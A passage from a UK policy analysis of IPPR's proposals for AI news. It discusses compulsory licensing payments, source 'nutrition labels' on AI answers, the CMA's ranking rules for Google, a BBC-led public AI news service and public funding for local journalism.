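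Meta, the owner of Facebook, has paid publishers less steadily. It stopped paying them directly in 2022 and closed its Facebook News tab in 2024. It has since signed nine AI content deals, according to The Irish Times (2026), including one with News Corp reportedly worth up to $50 million a year. A payment that a company can stop when its strategy changes is a poor basis for hiring reporters. This is a reason to make payment a legal duty with a published formula, though publishers would still depend on AI companies and have an interest in their success. Interface's brief therefore treats public funding as a way to make news organisations less reliant on platforms.

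AI companies might also respond to compulsory payment by dropping news. In 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying under a new law. The threat is credible from an AI company that can answer most questions without British journalism, but less so from one that wants to answer questions about today's events. Meta's return to licensing suggests this, because its AI assistant needs current news to keep people inside its apps. Australia is a partial counterexample to Canada. Ponsford notes that Google's Showcase payments were most generous in Australia because legislators were toughest there.

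Dropping news from AI search would also have different effects than dropping it from Facebook did. When Meta blocked news, Canadian publishers lost the links that brought them readers. If Google stopped writing overviews of news stories, its ordinary results would still link to publishers, and more people might click on them. Chatbots have no such page of results. If ChatGPT stopped using British newspapers, it could still answer questions about British politics from government websites, press releases and foreign outlets it could use for free, so its users would lose more than the newspapers would.

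## Would labels and public funding improve AI news?

Even if AI companies paid for every article they used, people would still not know what had shaped an answer, and towns without a reporter would still lack one. IPPR also proposes labels and public funding to address these problems. Labels would probably be more useful to researchers and regulators than to readers. Public funding could do more good, though a BBC AI service would still depend on journalists to report the news first.

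### What a nutrition label would show

IPPR's proposed label would show what kinds of sources an AI news answer draws on, such as peer-reviewed studies and professional journalism, and how the tool selected them. Tobitt reported that the label would also give people a more active choice about the answers they receive. The brief from interface, which Powell also co-wrote, recommends such labels too.

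Here is an invented example, which is an illustration and not IPPR's design. Someone asks whether hospital waiting lists in Leeds are getting shorter. The tool answers that they have fallen by 4 per cent since the spring because hospitals are sending more patients to private clinics. The label might look like this:

| Line on the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | One page of official statistics, one newspaper article, one company press release; no peer-reviewed studies |
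| Selection | The tool found 20 pages and read six; three publishers blocked it |
| Payments | The tool's developer pays the newspaper for its articles |
| Support | The figure comes from the official statistics, the explanation only from the press release |
| Choices | Leave out press releases; add local news |

The label shows readers that the explanation comes from a company with something to sell. With three links and no label, both halves of the answer would look equally reliable.

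### Could the label be accurate?

A list of links doesn't show how an AI tool chose them. A search for "waiting lists falling" brings up different pages from "waiting list crisis", and the tool drops any pages it can't open or doesn't need. The developer may have instructed it to prefer certain kinds of site. The model may also write a sentence from its training and link to a page that happens to support it.

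Software can record most of these steps as they happen. Training is harder to record because developers can't reliably trace a sentence back to the training articles that led the model to write it, so an honest label would have to mark some information as unknown.

The software around the model should fill in the label from its own log, because the model's explanation for picking a source can be plausible but unrelated to how it picked the source. Outside auditors should be able to check that log.

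Somebody would also have to decide what counts as professional journalism. Tobitt (2026), in *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube*, reports that ministers are already consulting on how to categorise publishers for the government's plan to make "trustworthy" news easier to find on social and video platforms. A loose definition would admit partisan sites that call themselves news, while a strict one could shut out new local outlets. AI companies could also game the categories, for example by citing a peer-reviewed study that the answer barely uses.

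### Would people notice it, and would it change anything?

Many people would probably ignore an accurate label. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Only 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 per cent for AI Mode.

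These are intentions, and people tend to overstate how often they check things. The study also found that an overview made people 18 per cent less likely to click through to a source, whereas Pew's American research found that clicks nearly halved. The AOP has an interest in showing that AI answers keep readers away, because its members want AI companies to pay them. But the low figures fit what publishers see in their traffic. A label that people had to tap to open would probably do no better than a link.

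People do seem to care about the source once they notice it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that, in the same study, trust in an answer was above 90 per cent when people completely trusted the source it cited, around 25 per cent when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and about 10 per cent when they completely distrusted it. This is a correlation, and people who trust newspapers may be more trusting in general, though that is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 points.

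This is hard to reconcile with Yang's finding that source quality barely affected users' satisfaction. Satisfaction differs from trust, but a simpler explanation may be that a survey makes people look at the source, which they mostly don't do in everyday use.

If labels did make people look, they might not have the effect IPPR wants, because people might judge an answer by their trust in the outlet rather than by whether the tool summarised it correctly. Someone who distrusts the BBC might reject an accurate answer because the label names it, and someone who likes the Guardian might accept a garbled summary of a Guardian article.

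The experimental evidence on source labels is also discouraging. Kevin Aslett and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the United States, which *Science Advances* published in 2022. They asked some participants to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds to show how credible its staff consider each site. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data for 968 of them. After three weeks they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sites, and they could rule out even small effects on belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter. The evidence of a real improvement among the heaviest consumers of misinformation was only suggestive.

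The trial predates AI answers, and a label on an AI answer might work differently. Readers might notice it more easily, because an AI tool shows one answer with one label, while NewsGuard's shields appear on a crowded page. But readers would have to weigh several facts on IPPR's label, whereas they can understand a shield's rating at a glance.

One trial isn't conclusive, but large effects on the average reader look unlikely. *The future of news*, a report by a UK House of Lords committee, also warned against relying too heavily on labelling.

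Labels can still help people who never read them, and this is a better argument for labels than any effect on readers. When American regulators made food companies list trans fats, many companies changed their recipes. If AI companies had to publish their labels in bulk, researchers could check whether paid partners get more links than similar outlets, a question IPPR's test could not settle.

### What Google must already disclose

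The nearest thing to a label in British regulation is a duty Google owes to publishers. Under the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, Google must rank unpaid search results by objective criteria, including those in its AI search features. It must not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has a commercial deal with it or has exercised a legal right. Some respondents wanted the rule to mention AI licensing deals by name, but the CMA decided that its wording already covered them. So a newspaper's deal with Google should not win it a better place in AI Overviews, but the rule does not stop OpenAI from favouring its own partners.

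Google must also explain how it ranks results and warn publishers of important changes. It has to give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, such as a new spam policy, and at least 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers send feedback about a change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must notify the CMA. But Google can withhold information that would help people manipulate the rankings or might significantly harm its legitimate business interests.

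Readers would learn very little from this. The rule requires Google to describe its ranking system in general, but not to describe a particular answer, as a nutrition label does. Google could publish all its criteria without revealing that an overview about Leeds hospitals relied on a clinic's press release. The CMA's separate rule on crediting publishers gives readers names and links, but doesn't explain why Google chose those publishers.

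### The case for a BBC-led service

IPPR wants public money to back what its press release calls a "BBC-led public interest AI news service". A public service could publish its rules for choosing sources and label every answer, even if commercial companies refused to. It would also give people an AI tool that uses BBC journalism, which ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite in IPPR's test. The BBC already has an audience, too. *Britain's story*, a UK government consultation paper on the BBC's future, puts the broadcaster's monthly reach at 94 per cent of adults.

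That reach is also the main objection to the service. IPPR complained that a single outlet received an average of 34 per cent of each tool's news links, and a service that used only BBC journalism would give one outlet 100 per cent. However, a "BBC-led" service could also use other publishers' work, and it would add variety if its rules required it to.

Other publishers would still have reason to object, because if the BBC's tool summarised a local paper's investigation, the reader might never visit the paper, as with Google. The BBC would have to pay for the articles it used, which could make it an early customer for the collective licence that IPPR proposes. The Lords committee wanted the BBC's local news to draw rivals in instead of crowding them out, and the same test would suit an AI service.

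How a service is funded also matters to its competitors. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Stephen Lotinga of Sky said a subscription-funded BBC would raise concerns about the effect on other subscription businesses. A BBC AI tool that charged its users would probably meet the same resistance, though Lotinga was not talking about AI.

Editorial independence is harder to protect in an AI tool than in a broadcast. Everyone can replay the same news bulletin, but an AI tool gives different people different answers, so a slant towards the government would be difficult to prove or disprove. The BBC would need to let outsiders test the tool regularly. Ending political appointments to the BBC's board, as a Commons committee recommended in the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), would also help.

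The BBC would also need a language model. If it rented one from OpenAI or Google, it would depend on the companies whose influence IPPR wants to reduce. It could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, but that takes money and skilled staff. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, has warned that further savings could weaken the BBC's data and cyber capability and delay replacing ageing technology (Priestley, 2026, *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings*).

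### What the charter review has proposed

The BBC's royal charter, its constitutional basis, expires at the end of 2027, so the government has to decide soon what the BBC should do about AI. An unofficial summary of the government's December 2025 proposals, *UK Government Calls on BBC to Lead Public AI Literacy* (2025), describes a role for the BBC as a "trusted guide" that helps people understand AI, which is a different job from answering their questions about the news.

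The Commons committee went further in October 2026, recommending new public purposes for the BBC on technology and on combating misinformation. An AI news service would fit both, but these are broad aims that the BBC could meet in cheaper ways.

A Lords committee was more cautious in September, saying in the UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) that ministers must either fund any new duties or accept that the BBC will do less elsewhere. It also said that when the BBC distributes programmes through platforms such as YouTube, it finds viewers but loses control over presentation, audience data and its direct relationship with the public. Licensing BBC news to ChatGPT would involve much the same trade-off, but it would probably be cheaper than a new service and reach people who would never open a BBC chatbot, so the BBC should at least consider doing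 both.

Money is the biggest obstacle. *MPs to quiz Culture Secretary on BBC future* (Mann, 2026) reports that the government's consultation ruled out replacing the licence fee with another form of public funding. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that extending the fee, at its current price, to streaming could raise another £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). An AI service would have to compete for that money with everything else the BBC does. The politics are also difficult. Ed Vaizey said he was "open-mouthed" at how the government had ended up on the defensive over BBC funding (PoliticsHome, 3 December 2026, *Government Handling of BBC Funding Story Is “Mind Boggling”, Says Ex-Culture Minister*).

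### Paying for the reporting itself

If no reporter attends a council meeting, an AI tool can only repeat the council's own account of it. Public funding for local and investigative journalism addresses this problem more directly than a new AI service would.

Investigations are expensive, and rivals and AI tools can repeat the findings within minutes. Much of the benefit also goes to people who never read the original, such as residents whose council stops wasting their money. Publishers can't charge them for that, so the market tends to produce too little of this work, and licensing deals that pay by use won't make up the shortfall.

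Public money would also give publishers an income that does not depend on technology companies, but it could make them dependent on ministers. Having an independent body distribute the money, under a funding settlement lasting several years, would reduce that risk. The body should pay for reporters in places that lack them rather than spread the money evenly, because local media vary a lot. The UK government notes in its plan for local media that local radio listening has fallen since 2005, although the number of commercial stations has grown.

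Public funding could build on an existing BBC scheme, which pays for reporters at local news organisations to cover councils and shares their stories with other outlets. The UK government wants the BBC's next charter to encourage more partnerships with local news outlets. If there isn't enough money for both reporters and an AI service, reporters should come first, since every AI tool could then draw on what they find.
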